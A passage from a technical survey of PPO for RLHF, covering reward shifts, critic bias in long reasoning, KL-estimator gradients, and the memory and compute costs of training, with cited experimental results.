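The first gradient step is the same in all three cases, because a constant shift cancels in the average. After that, clipping stops it from cancelling. With the negative shift, PPO pushes all three responses down, and C, whose advantage is the least negative, gains the probability that A and B lose. C's probability nearly triples in one round, despite a clipping range of 20%. With real samples, the shift also adds noise, as a missing baseline does.

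Both effects fade as the critic learns the shift. Advantage normalisation removes a constant shared by all prompts, but not one that varies between prompts. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by training on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels any constant added to both rewards.

Other constants do change the optimum. In the summarisation recipe, a response that fails to end within the limit gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model's output is meaningless without an end token. This score discourages unfinished responses only if ordinary responses score above −1. If they average −3, the same rule rewards the model for never finishing.

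A constant added to every token, as opposed to every response, also matters, because longer responses collect it more often. Reward whitening, an optional step that Huang and colleagues tested, can add one by accident. It subtracts the mean m of the token rewards, divides by their standard deviation s, and then adds the mean back, which turns a token reward R_t into

R_t/s + m(1 − 1/s)

The second term is the same for every token. For a 30-token summary that scores 3 and has no KL penalty, m is 0.1 and s is 0.54, so whitening scales the score to 5.6 and subtracts 0.09 for each token. Ten more tokens would lower the total by the equivalent of nearly half a point of the original reward. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found that whitening made summaries shorter. GPT-3.5 judged the whitened model's summaries worse overall, but whitening made little difference among summaries of similar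 length.

### Which sensitivities belong to PPO

Much of this trouble would arise in any method that trains a model on its own samples. The scale of the reward relative to β is part of the objective, and the noise from small batches affects every policy gradient. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation (2026)* runs into the scale problem without using PPO. It trains a student model on the student's own responses, and the reward is the log ratio of a teacher's probabilities after reinforcement learning to its probabilities before. By the formula for π*, that log ratio equals the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, minus log Z. Nobody can determine the teacher's β from its weights, so no single KL coefficient suits every pair of models, and the method needs an adaptive one.

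Sample reuse causes instability without a critic as well. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained 80 models on mathematics problems. Half used GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The other half replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty, maximising

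ρ_t Â_t − |Â_t| (ρ_t − 1)²/(2ε)

When the advantage is positive, this expression peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε. Above that value, its gradient pushes a token's ratio back down, whereas clipping only sets the gradient to zero.

With one gradient step per batch, the two methods are identical. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The quadratic penalty delayed the problem, but two of the three base models still broke down at 16 passes. Splitting the batch into up to eight minibatches did not cause a collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes, which GRPO otherwise tolerated.

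Çağatan and colleagues also ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter model with a clipped version of RLOO, whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Responses grew longer as the reward rose, and the average score on six general benchmarks fell from 0.603 to 0.531. With the quadratic penalty and the other settings unchanged, the score fell only to 0.577. None of these experiments included PPO with a critic, but PPO uses the same clipping and also trains on outdated samples, so it should be vulnerable to the same failures.

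A critic can make training steadier. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to act over many turns on a simulated shopping site and in a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO collapsed in three of five settings and PPO in none. In the setting where collapses were most frequent, GRPO still collapsed when they stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation or removed the KL penalty. Using more varied questions in each batch only delayed the collapse.

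Li and colleagues largely agreed with Çağatan and colleagues that smaller minibatches are a safer way to get more updates from a batch than extra passes over it. They also found that PPO did best with a single response per question, probably because a wider range of questions helps the critic generalise.

The settings specific to PPO concern the critic. Li and colleagues had to set γ and λ to 1 when they treated each token as an action. Responses could run to thousands of tokens, and at γ = 0.999 a reward 3,000 tokens away is discounted to 5% of its value. In their own variant, which treats a whole turn as one action, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well.

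They found training just as sensitive to the two learning rates. Slight changes to either could make it fail, and the critic's rate had to be five to ten times the policy's. Glass and colleagues used a factor of ten. But Xu and colleagues got their best results when the critic's rate was half the policy's, and Huang and colleagues used the same rate for both. The right ratio evidently depends on the task and on how good the critic is at the start, so a developer who moves PPO to a new task has to tune it again.

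## Experiments on PPO's two estimates: the value network and the KL penalty

PPO has to estimate the average reward still to come and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, because neither can be computed exactly. Bias in either estimate can move the policy away from π* no matter how long training lasts.

### Spreading one score over thousands of tokens

A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a math problem, and a program then checks the answer and returns a single score. Credit assignment means deciding how much each token contributed to that score. REINFORCE and GRPO give every token in a response the same credit, while PPO uses the critic to assign credit to each token separately. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls PPO's method finer but approximate, because an accurate critic is very hard to train on texts this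 long.

GAE's λ sets how much of this work the critic does. If the critic is accurate, the surprises at different tokens are uncorrelated. If they also have equal variance, the advantage of a token with 1,000 more to come has about 1,000 times the variance of a single surprise at λ = 1, but only about 10 times at λ = 0.95. However, at λ = 0.95 the final score reaches that token with a weight of only 5 × 10⁻²³, so the advantage relies on the critic's prediction of the score instead.

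By default, the same λ also affects the critic's training target, which is its current prediction plus the advantage. At λ = 1, this target is the actual outcome. At lower values, the target for an early token consists largely of the critic's own predictions for slightly later tokens, so the influence of the final score spreads back to the start of a response only gradually.

### Collapse in long reasoning

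Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some artificial ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used no KL penalty, so the experiment tests only whether PPO can raise the reward. They kept two common defaults, λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

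The team traced the collapse to how the critic was initialized. A reward model's outputs before the end of a response are untrained and tend to be lower at earlier tokens. A critic copied from it therefore predicts a small rise at almost every token, and GAE treats each rise as a sign that the token was better than expected. Suppose the prediction climbs steadily from −4 to 0 over 1,000 tokens. Each token then contributes a rise of 0.004, and at λ = 0.95 these rises add up to a spurious advantage of 0.08 for most of the response and less near the end. Yuan and colleagues measured a similar pattern, with larger advantages for earlier tokens, and argued that it led the model to stop sooner. The answer checker did not favor short responses, and the collapse disappeared once they corrected the critic.

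Their correction, value pretraining, was to freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic on the actual outcomes before starting reinforcement learning. They also used different values of λ for the two estimates, 1 for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

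| Value pretraining | λ, critic | λ, policy | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 |

Doubling the token limit raised the single-attempt score to 48.8%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, therefore combines the effects of the new method and a longer limit.

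The drop in the last row suggests that noise in the advantages hurts the policy. The evidence that the critic needs λ = 1 is weaker. The paper also reports a run "without" separate values of λ, but that run's AIME scores are identical to those in the last row, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. In another comparison, scores varied with the amount of pretraining, from 20.6% after 50 steps to 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. The paper suggests that the longest run may have overfitted the critic. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

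When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage includes the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that a critic trained with a different λ adds no bias, but in this case that is true only of its prediction at the current token, which acts as a baseline.

The same group at ByteDance extended the recipe. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ for the policy depend on the response's length l:

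λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. In both cases, the weight of the final score falls to about 37% at a distance from the end equal to 5% of the response's length, whereas with a fixed λ of 0.95 it falls that far 20 tokens from the end. The critic still supplies nearly all of the signal for the first three quarters of a response.

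They combined this with six other changes and then removed each change in turn. The scores are average percentages on AIME 2024.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit (1.28) | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
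| Without an extra term for imitating correct responses | 54 |
| With one response per prompt instead of 16 | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses all concern the critic or how PPO uses it. The individual losses add up to 123 points, but the full method gained only 55, so the changes depend on one another and the gain can't be split neatly among them. The overall gain is reliable, since three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61.

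### How accurate is the critic?

A better exam score does not show that the critic's predictions are right. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions with the policy's true chance of solving a problem from a given point. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the predictions were biased. The critic's rankings of alternative next steps in a solution were barely better than chance.

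The team then replaced the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, they sample several continuations of the unfinished solution from the policy and use their average reward as the value. This is possible because text generation can restart from any point, which most reinforcement learning environments don't allow. The estimate is unbiased even with one continuation, but it is noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from ten continuations is typically off by 16 percentage points. That error is large compared with the effect of most steps, which hardly change the chance of success. But these errors are independent and cancel over a large batch, unlike a critic's bias.

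Kazemnejad and colleagues first tuned PPO extensively, then kept its settings and changed only the advantage estimates. The new version beat PPO on two sets of mathematics problems and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, even though each round took longer. It also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and KL divergence. This result bears most directly on PPO's distance from π*, because it means critic errors kept a well-tuned PPO from reaching the accuracy attainable at the same KL divergence.

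*SPPO* (2026) reports that, in long responses, a poor critic's predictions for correct and incorrect solutions separated only near the end. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the outcome minus the critic's prediction. The prediction rose late in a correct solution, so the tokens before the rise all got similar credit and those after it got almost none, whatever they contributed. In an incorrect solution, the critic failed to penalise the steps where the reasoning went wrong.

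Researchers disagree about how to fix the value network. *SPPO* treats the whole response as a single action, so it no longer assigns credit to individual tokens. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the problem to having the critic estimate a value in a single pass, and has it reason in text first. *TPPO* (2026) keeps a numerical critic but computes its prediction by summing one output per token on a log-odds scale.

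All of this work concerns reasoning. Ordinary RLHF has shorter responses and graded scores, so the same failures should be milder there. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied credit assignment with a preference-based reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy. They rewrote each sentence of a response in several ways, measured how the reward changed, and used the results to divide the score among sentences. A small network then divided each sentence's share among its tokens.

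In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO 53% of the time, tied 10.5% and lost 36.5%. Dividing credit by token alone made training more likely to become unstable early at high learning rates, while dividing it by sentence was steadier, so finer credit is not always better when the score is noisy. The policy with the highest reward had also moved furthest from the reference model, so these results do not show that it was closer to π*. In practice, the method rescales PPO's advantages token by token, which may not preserve the gradient of the original objective.

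### Two estimates of KL divergence

PPO's estimate of the KL divergence looks much simpler, since the program already has the probabilities it needs. For a sampled response or token, let u be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Two estimates are common:

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 is the log ratio that the original RLHF projects used. John Schulman proposed K3 in 2020 as a less noisy alternative. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. Since u averages 1 over samples from the policy, the added term averages zero, and both estimates equal the KL divergence on average. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single sample.

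In the earlier example, two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference model. If the policy gives A a 60% probability, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.20 for K1 but only 0.005 for K3. If the policy gives A 90%, the standard deviations are 0.66 and 0.67, so K3 no longer has the lower one.

### How an unbiased estimate gives a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimate can have the right average but the wrong gradient. As in the derivation of the policy gradient, the weights affect the average of an estimate k both through the sampling and through k itself:

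∇E[k] = E[k ∇log π] + E[∇k]

If a program subtracts k from the reward, it treats k as a constant and computes only E[k ∇log π]. If it adds k to the loss instead, it differentiates k and computes only E[∇k].

For K1, E[∇k] is zero, as in that derivation. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss gives no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, E[∇k] is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), which has the two distributions in the wrong order. K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

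The table shows the average gradient with respect to the log odds of A when the policy gives A a probability of 90%. The correct value is 0.20. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| K3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model, and K3 in the loss pulls it back twice as hard as it should. When the policy gives A only 60%, K3 in the loss produces a pull of 0.100, close to the correct 0.097, while K3 in the reward produces almost none (−0.003). So the choice matters most once the policy has moved far from the reference model.

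Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out where K3 in the loss leads. When a response is a single action, the best policy under this penalty is

β π_ref(y | x) / (c − r(x, y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, this policy gives C 94% and A and B about 3% each, whereas π* gives C 99.99%. At β = 1, it gives C 48% instead of 34%. So K3 in the loss changes the target itself.

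They confirmed this on problems small enough to calculate π* exactly. They started training from the reference model and tracked KL(π‖π*). With a correct gradient, the policy moved towards π* and stopped at a distance that was smaller with more samples per step. With K1 or K3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to π* than the reference model was, and with K3 it converged to that loss's own target.

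They also point out that K3's restraining effect in the loss is an accident. Multiplying u − 1 by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the effect by that constant. A third estimate, half the square of log u, is biased, but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient for a single action.

### Tests on language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They began with a toy model that writes sequences of zeros and ones, where the probability of a one depends on how many ones came before it. The model has only two parameters, so they could calculate the exact gradient and compare it with estimates from 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. K1 in the reward had little bias. The other three combinations had much more, and K3 in the reward had the most.

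The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Combination | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Biased | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The results match the theory well. K1 in the loss destabilised Qwen at β = 1 and Llama at every value except 0.1. Where training stayed stable, accuracy was similar to accuracy with no penalty. The collapses with K3 in the reward are also expected, because this penalty can push the policy away from the reference model.

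K1 in the reward also produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains in accuracy were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The team also tested K3 in both the reward and the loss, where the two parts add up to the correct gradient. Training was stable, and the results were better than with K3 in the loss alone. This is strong evidence that placing K3 only in the loss, rather than the formula for K3, causes the collapses.

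The accuracy comparison is less conclusive, because some of the disadvantage of K3 in the loss may come from a stronger penalty. Larger values of β lowered accuracy in these experiments, and K3 in the loss can act like a larger β, as it does in the two-response example. Comparing the methods at equal divergence from the reference model would separate this effect from any other disadvantage of K3.

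Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which has no critic, so that other parts of PPO would not obscure the effect of the KL estimate. Their main runs were on-policy, with every gradient step using fresh samples. Once the policy has changed since the samples were drawn, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient. Even so, when the team split each batch of 1,024 responses into minibatches of 256, K1 in the reward still trained steadily, while K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward became even less stable. When the samples were several updates old, the two combinations that had been stable on-policy, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, stabilised training that failed without a KL penalty.

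### Penalties on later tokens

A token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would rarely write, and each later token then incurs its own KL penalty. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that putting the penalty in the loss ignores this effect, because each token's penalty is differentiated separately. PPO's original arrangement, with the penalty in the reward, includes the effect because GAE counts later penalties in a token's advantage. But at λ = 0.95, penalties 100 tokens ahead affect that advantage almost entirely through the critic, so a poor critic also distorts the KL penalty.

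Yao and colleagues found that K1 in the reward made GRPO collapse with all three models they tried, although Shah and colleagues found it the most reliable choice. The likely reason is that GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and the division scales those differences up to a standard deviation of one, however small β is. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and neither does the GRPO variant in one of Shah and colleagues' experiments with older samples. PPO normalises advantages across a whole batch, if at all, so this problem should affect it much less.

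Yao and colleagues' method keeps GRPO's normalised reward unchanged, then subtracts the penalties for the current token and all later ones. With 16 attempts per problem, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 64% of AIME 2024, compared with 51% when the penalty was in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model did worse with their method, solving 41% compared with 47% for the penalty in the loss.

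### A less noisy estimate, and why PPO cannot simply adopt it

When used in the reward, K1 is unbiased but noisy, because it uses only the token that the policy sampled. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by averaging over the whole vocabulary. At each position of a sampled response, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and it adds these up. The models output all these probabilities anyway, so this adds little computation. The estimate is unbiased and provably no noisier than K1, a guarantee that K3 lacks.

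They measured the divergence between two versions of GPT-2 on film reviews, generating 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, K1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The new estimate reduced the standard deviation to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. K3, calculated on whole responses, averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The reference model gave some rare responses a far higher probability than the policy did, which produced very large values of u and numerical errors.

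The lower noise also helped training. Amini and colleagues used RLOO to train 18 models with each estimate, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best combinations of reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimate. Among those with a divergence below 5 nats, the share was 95%. The K1 runs also varied more between repetitions. Noise in the KL estimate can therefore leave a policy further from π* even when the gradient is correct on average.

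These experiments did not use PPO, which calculates its log ratios only once per round, from π_old, and then uses the ratio π/π_old to correct for changes in the policy. With a full correction for each response, Amini and colleagues show that PPO's estimate averages

KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old)

At the start of a round, the second term and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty is correct. As the policy moves away from π_old, PPO underestimates the divergence and relies on clipping to keep the missing part small.

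Amini and colleagues warn against simply substituting their estimate for the log ratio in PPO, because the average over the vocabulary uses π_old's probabilities and the correction for the sampled token no longer fits it. The problem arises even at the first gradient step, because the average is the same whichever token the policy samples. Subtracting it from the reward therefore only adds a baseline for that token, which cancels out of the token's gradient. The penalty would still affect earlier tokens, but it would have no effect on a single-token response. Amini and colleagues avoided this in training by averaging the gradient over the vocabulary as well.

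## Resource measurements: memory, computation and time

Supervised fine-tuning trains one network on a fixed set of texts, whereas PPO needs four networks and requires the policy to write new training texts in every round. These two requirements account for most of the memory and time PPO uses.

### Four networks in memory

The policy writes the responses, the reward model scores them, the reference model gives the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the value network makes the predictions used to compute the advantages. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces software for running RLHF on many GPUs, explains that these four networks differ in what a GPU has to store. The reward model and reference model never change, so the GPUs need only store their weights. For the policy and value network, the GPUs must also store gradients and the optimiser's running statistics.

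A common setup takes 16 bytes per trained parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, its gradient takes 2 more, and the other 12 hold a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For networks with 7 billion parameters each, the totals in gigabytes are:

| Method | Policy | Value network | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
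|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| RLOO or GRPO | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| DPO | 112 | – | 14 | – | 126 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

The value network accounts for 44% of PPO's total memory. Storing gradients in 32 bits, as Sheng and colleagues did, would add 28 GB. Most of these experiments used GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four of them before it processes any text.

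Processing text takes a lot more memory. During generation, a model caches intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them for the next one. In *ReaL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024) list the dimensions of the Llama models they trained. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these imply a cache of 0.13 MB per token, or 137 GB for 512 texts of 2,048 tokens generated together. The 13-billion-parameter model would need 859 GB for the same batch because its design is less compact. Software can free this memory before the training stage begins, or generate the batch in smaller groups.

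Mei and colleagues also calculate that the model's outputs for the whole vocabulary at every position in such a batch would fill 250 GB. Most programs therefore keep only the probability of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues' less noisy KL estimate needs the outputs for the whole vocabulary, so a program has to compute it in small pieces and discard each one.

### Saving memory

The policy and critic can share one network with two output layers, which reduces the 252 GB to about 140 GB. Stiennon and colleagues kept the two separate because updates to the value function can partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *OpenRLHF* that the critic in a shared network cannot start from the reward model's weights.

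LoRA saves more memory because it trains only small added matrices. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used it to run PPO on LLaMA 7B with two A100 GPUs instead of eight. They trained 16.7 million parameters, which take about 0.3 GB at 16 bytes each, so the four frozen networks make up almost all of the remaining 56 GB. In principle, two frozen copies would be enough, because the reference model is the policy with its added matrices switched off, and the reward model can be the critic without its own.

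Sun and colleagues' LoRA model beat an older OpenAI model in 47.5% of comparisons, against 46.7% for a published model whose developers had trained all the weights. Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to repeat the full training, and their run was about two and a half times as long as the published one. LoRA looks competitive with full training on this task, but the experiment can't establish that it is better.

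Removing the KL penalty gave a win rate of 48.2%, which suggests that developers using LoRA could drop the reference model too. But removing the penalty changes the objective, and a win rate does not measure distance from π*. Training 0.2% of the weights also restricts which policies the network can reach, and Sun and colleagues suspect that this restriction partly substitutes for the penalty. LoRA also needs its own tuning, since leaving one scaling factor at its default value lowered the win rate by about six percentage points.

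Other ways to save memory don't change the trained network. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference model's weights in ordinary computer memory and swaps them with the policy's when it needs the reference probabilities. It does the same with the reward model and critic. Hu, Wu and colleagues move the optimiser's data out of GPU memory, which would free 168 of the 252 GB in the example. Both methods take time to transfer the data.

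A developer can also save memory by using a smaller reward model and critic. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) paired a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 350-million-parameter reward model. If the critic is that small too, total memory falls from 468 GB to 240 GB, but the reward model's scores and the critic's predictions may be less accurate.

### Why generation takes so long

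A round has three stages: generating responses, scoring them and updating the weights. In Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues' setup, generation made up only about 20% of the computation but could take a large part of the time.

Generation is slow because each token depends on the previous ones, so the policy has to generate them one at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to read all the weights from its memory. With 7 billion parameters that is 14 GB, which takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds, so a response of 1,000 tokens takes at least 7 seconds however fast the chip can calculate. In training, the tokens are already known, so the GPU can process all of them in one pass. *OPPO* (2025) reports GPU utilisation below 40% during generation.

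Generating many responses together is more efficient because the GPU can read the weights once and use them for every response. But responses finish at different times. Suppose 99 responses have 500 tokens and one has 5,000. The GPU then spends 90% of the generation stage on a single response, and the batch uses 11% of its capacity.

The table shows how long one round of PPO took and the share of that time spent on generation. Hu, Wu and colleagues took the measurements in the first four rows after tuning DeepSpeed-Chat themselves.

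| Software | Policy, parameters | GPUs | Seconds per round | Generation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 7 billion | 16 | 855 | 69 |
| OpenRLHF | 7 billion | 16 | 471 | 56 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 70 billion | 32 | 10,407 | 33 |
| OpenRLHF | 70 billion | 32 | 4,489 | 50 |
| ReaL | 7 billion | 16 | 64 | 25 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 70 billion | 96 | 54 | 67 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 405 billion | 1,008 | 165 | 85 |

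The times are comparable only within the pairs from Hu, Wu and colleagues, because the other rounds used different GPUs and different numbers and lengths of responses. Generation's share of the time is more informative. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts it at more than 68.4%. Three of the seven rows in the table are close to or above that figure, but the other four are well below it, so generation does not have to take up most of the time. In ReaL's run, the updates took longer than generation, after Mei and colleagues had cut generation from 44 to 16 seconds. They also made every response the same length, so nothing had to wait for a slow one.

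The 405-billion-parameter model did not fit on one eight-GPU machine, so every token had to pass through several machines in sequence. Generation took 140 seconds, while the weight updates took 5.6 seconds.

Mei and colleagues also measured how much time the critic takes. In their simplest arrangement, with a policy and critic of 7 billion parameters each, the critic's predictions and updates took 31 of 123 seconds. Removing the critic would save about a quarter of the time, compared with 44% of the memory in the example.

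Responses are much longer in training on reasoning problems, often more than ten times as long. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Long-Tail*, found that generation took about 85% of the time in each step. In ByteDance's records for a 32-billion-parameter model, they also found that in most steps a few responses reached the length limit, while three quarters of all responses were far shorter. The training they describe uses GRPO, which has no critic, so this bottleneck affects methods that learn from fresh samples in general.

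### Faster software for the same algorithm

Generation and training suit different ways of dividing a model among GPUs. In training, each GPU can store a slice of the weights and fetch the rest when needed, because training makes only a few passes. Generation makes a pass for every token, so the repeated fetching slows it down. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that this slowed generation by a factor of about 20 until each machine gathered the full weights before generating and released them afterwards.

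Each round transfers the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter policy, and Sheng and colleagues cite a case where this took up to 36% of the round's time. Their software rearranges the weights with less communication, which reduced the overhead by up to 89%.

Each new system has reported large gains over its predecessors:

- OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as the tuned DeepSpeed-Chat. It spreads the networks over separate GPUs and uses software built for fast generation.
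- HybridFlow, which its developers released as verl, was on average 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat, 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF and 12.5 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner.
- ReaL, which searches automatically for a good way to assign the work to GPUs, was up to 3.6 times as fast as the systems its developers compared it with.

These ratios cannot be multiplied, because each team tested particular versions of the competing systems. The version of NeMo-Aligner in the HybridFlow comparison did not cache intermediate results during generation. Shen and colleagues describe a version with a much faster generator, and without that generator each step took 6.9 times as long. Much of the 12.5-fold gap may therefore come from the slower generator. Both Sheng and colleagues and Mei and colleagues fixed the length of every response, which removes the delays that long responses cause.

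*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes RLHFuse, which reduces those delays by sending each finished response to the reward model without waiting for the rest of the batch. Together with a similar change to the training stage, this raised throughput by up to 3.7 times.

Hu, Yang and colleagues use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them all in one pass, discarding any that fail. This does not change the policy's output distribution. But the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so the draft model's guesses get worse. Hu, Yang and colleagues therefore retrain the draft model on GPUs that have finished their short responses and would otherwise sit idle. Training ran at least 1.7 times as fast as with the best existing systems.

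All these changes save time without altering PPO's calculations, apart from rounding, so they don't directly affect how close the policy comes to π*. They can help indirectly, because a developer can use the saved time for more rounds or more attempts at tuning.

### The cost of a whole run

The original PPO runs took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their 175-billion-parameter model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 1.6% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3, and 12 times the 4.9 used for supervised fine-tuning. If these figures count operations and not hours, PPO's share of machine time was probably higher, because generation uses GPUs inefficiently.

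Figures for smaller projects vary widely. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning. Three years later, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues reported that the PPO stage for a model of that size took 4.1 hours on eight A100s, or 1.4 GPU-days, and cost about $132. Better software explains only part of the difference. Their run used about 132,000 responses, compared with a million in Huang and colleagues' reproduction of the summarisation work, and their reward model was tiny, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model and critic as large as the policy. Even with this lighter setup, PPO was the longest stage, taking 10.8 of the pipeline's 13.6 hours for a 13-billion-parameter policy on slightly smaller GPUs.

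For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a PPO iteration with 512 responses took about 330 seconds. The developers ran 200 to 400 iterations, which took about 18 to 37 hours in total.

Methods that do not generate responses during training can use much less compute. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 730 GPU-hours for PPO and 65 for methods that train on a fixed dataset, with 100,000 samples each. The PPO software had received little optimisation, and the speed-ups above suggest that a better system could close much of the elevenfold gap.

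Measurements of one run also understate the resources a developer needs, because PPO requires tuning. Trying four values of β with three learning rates takes 12 runs. At Llama 2's pace, doing them one after another on the same machines would take 9 to 18 days. Mei and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed number of GPUs must choose between finishing one run quickly and trying more settings at once. Using fewer GPUs per run is often more efficient, since tokens must still be generated in order however many GPUs are added. With NeMo-Aligner, four times as many GPUs made a 70-billion-parameter run only 3.35 times as fast.

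InstructGPT's 1.6% is a poor guide to current reasoning models. The ByteDance run took 11 days on 128 GPUs, or about 34,000 GPU-hours, to complete 385 steps. Pretraining the original LLaMA 7B took 82,000 GPU-hours, according to Sun and colleagues. The two runs used different models and GPUs, so their ratio does not give reinforcement learning's share of any model's training. But it suggests that reinforcement learning with long responses can require as much compute as a substantial pretraining run once did.

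### Training on older samples

Asynchronous training is the surest way to keep GPUs from waiting for one another. Some GPUs generate responses continuously while others update the weights, so the responses used for training come from a policy that is several updates old.

*OPPO* reports that with samples five steps old, reward rose more slowly per step and the final model was worse. Slower progress per step may be acceptable if the steps are fast enough. For example, halving the time per step shortens training as long as it needs fewer than twice as many steps. A worse final model is a more serious problem because longer training may not fix it. According to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), mainstream systems, including verl, still run the stages in order on one shared set of GPUs.

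When samples are old, clipping can exclude tokens before the update even begins. In ordinary PPO, π_old generates the responses and is also the centre of the clipping range. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, the latest policy gives it 0.15, and its advantage is positive. The ratio starts at 1.5, which is above the limit of 1.2 set by a clipping range of 0.2, so the token adds nothing to the policy gradient.

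One solution is to separate the two roles, as in a method called decoupled PPO. Write μ for the policy that produced the sample and π_prox for a recent copy of the policy being trained. The program measures ρ_t from π_prox and maximises the average of

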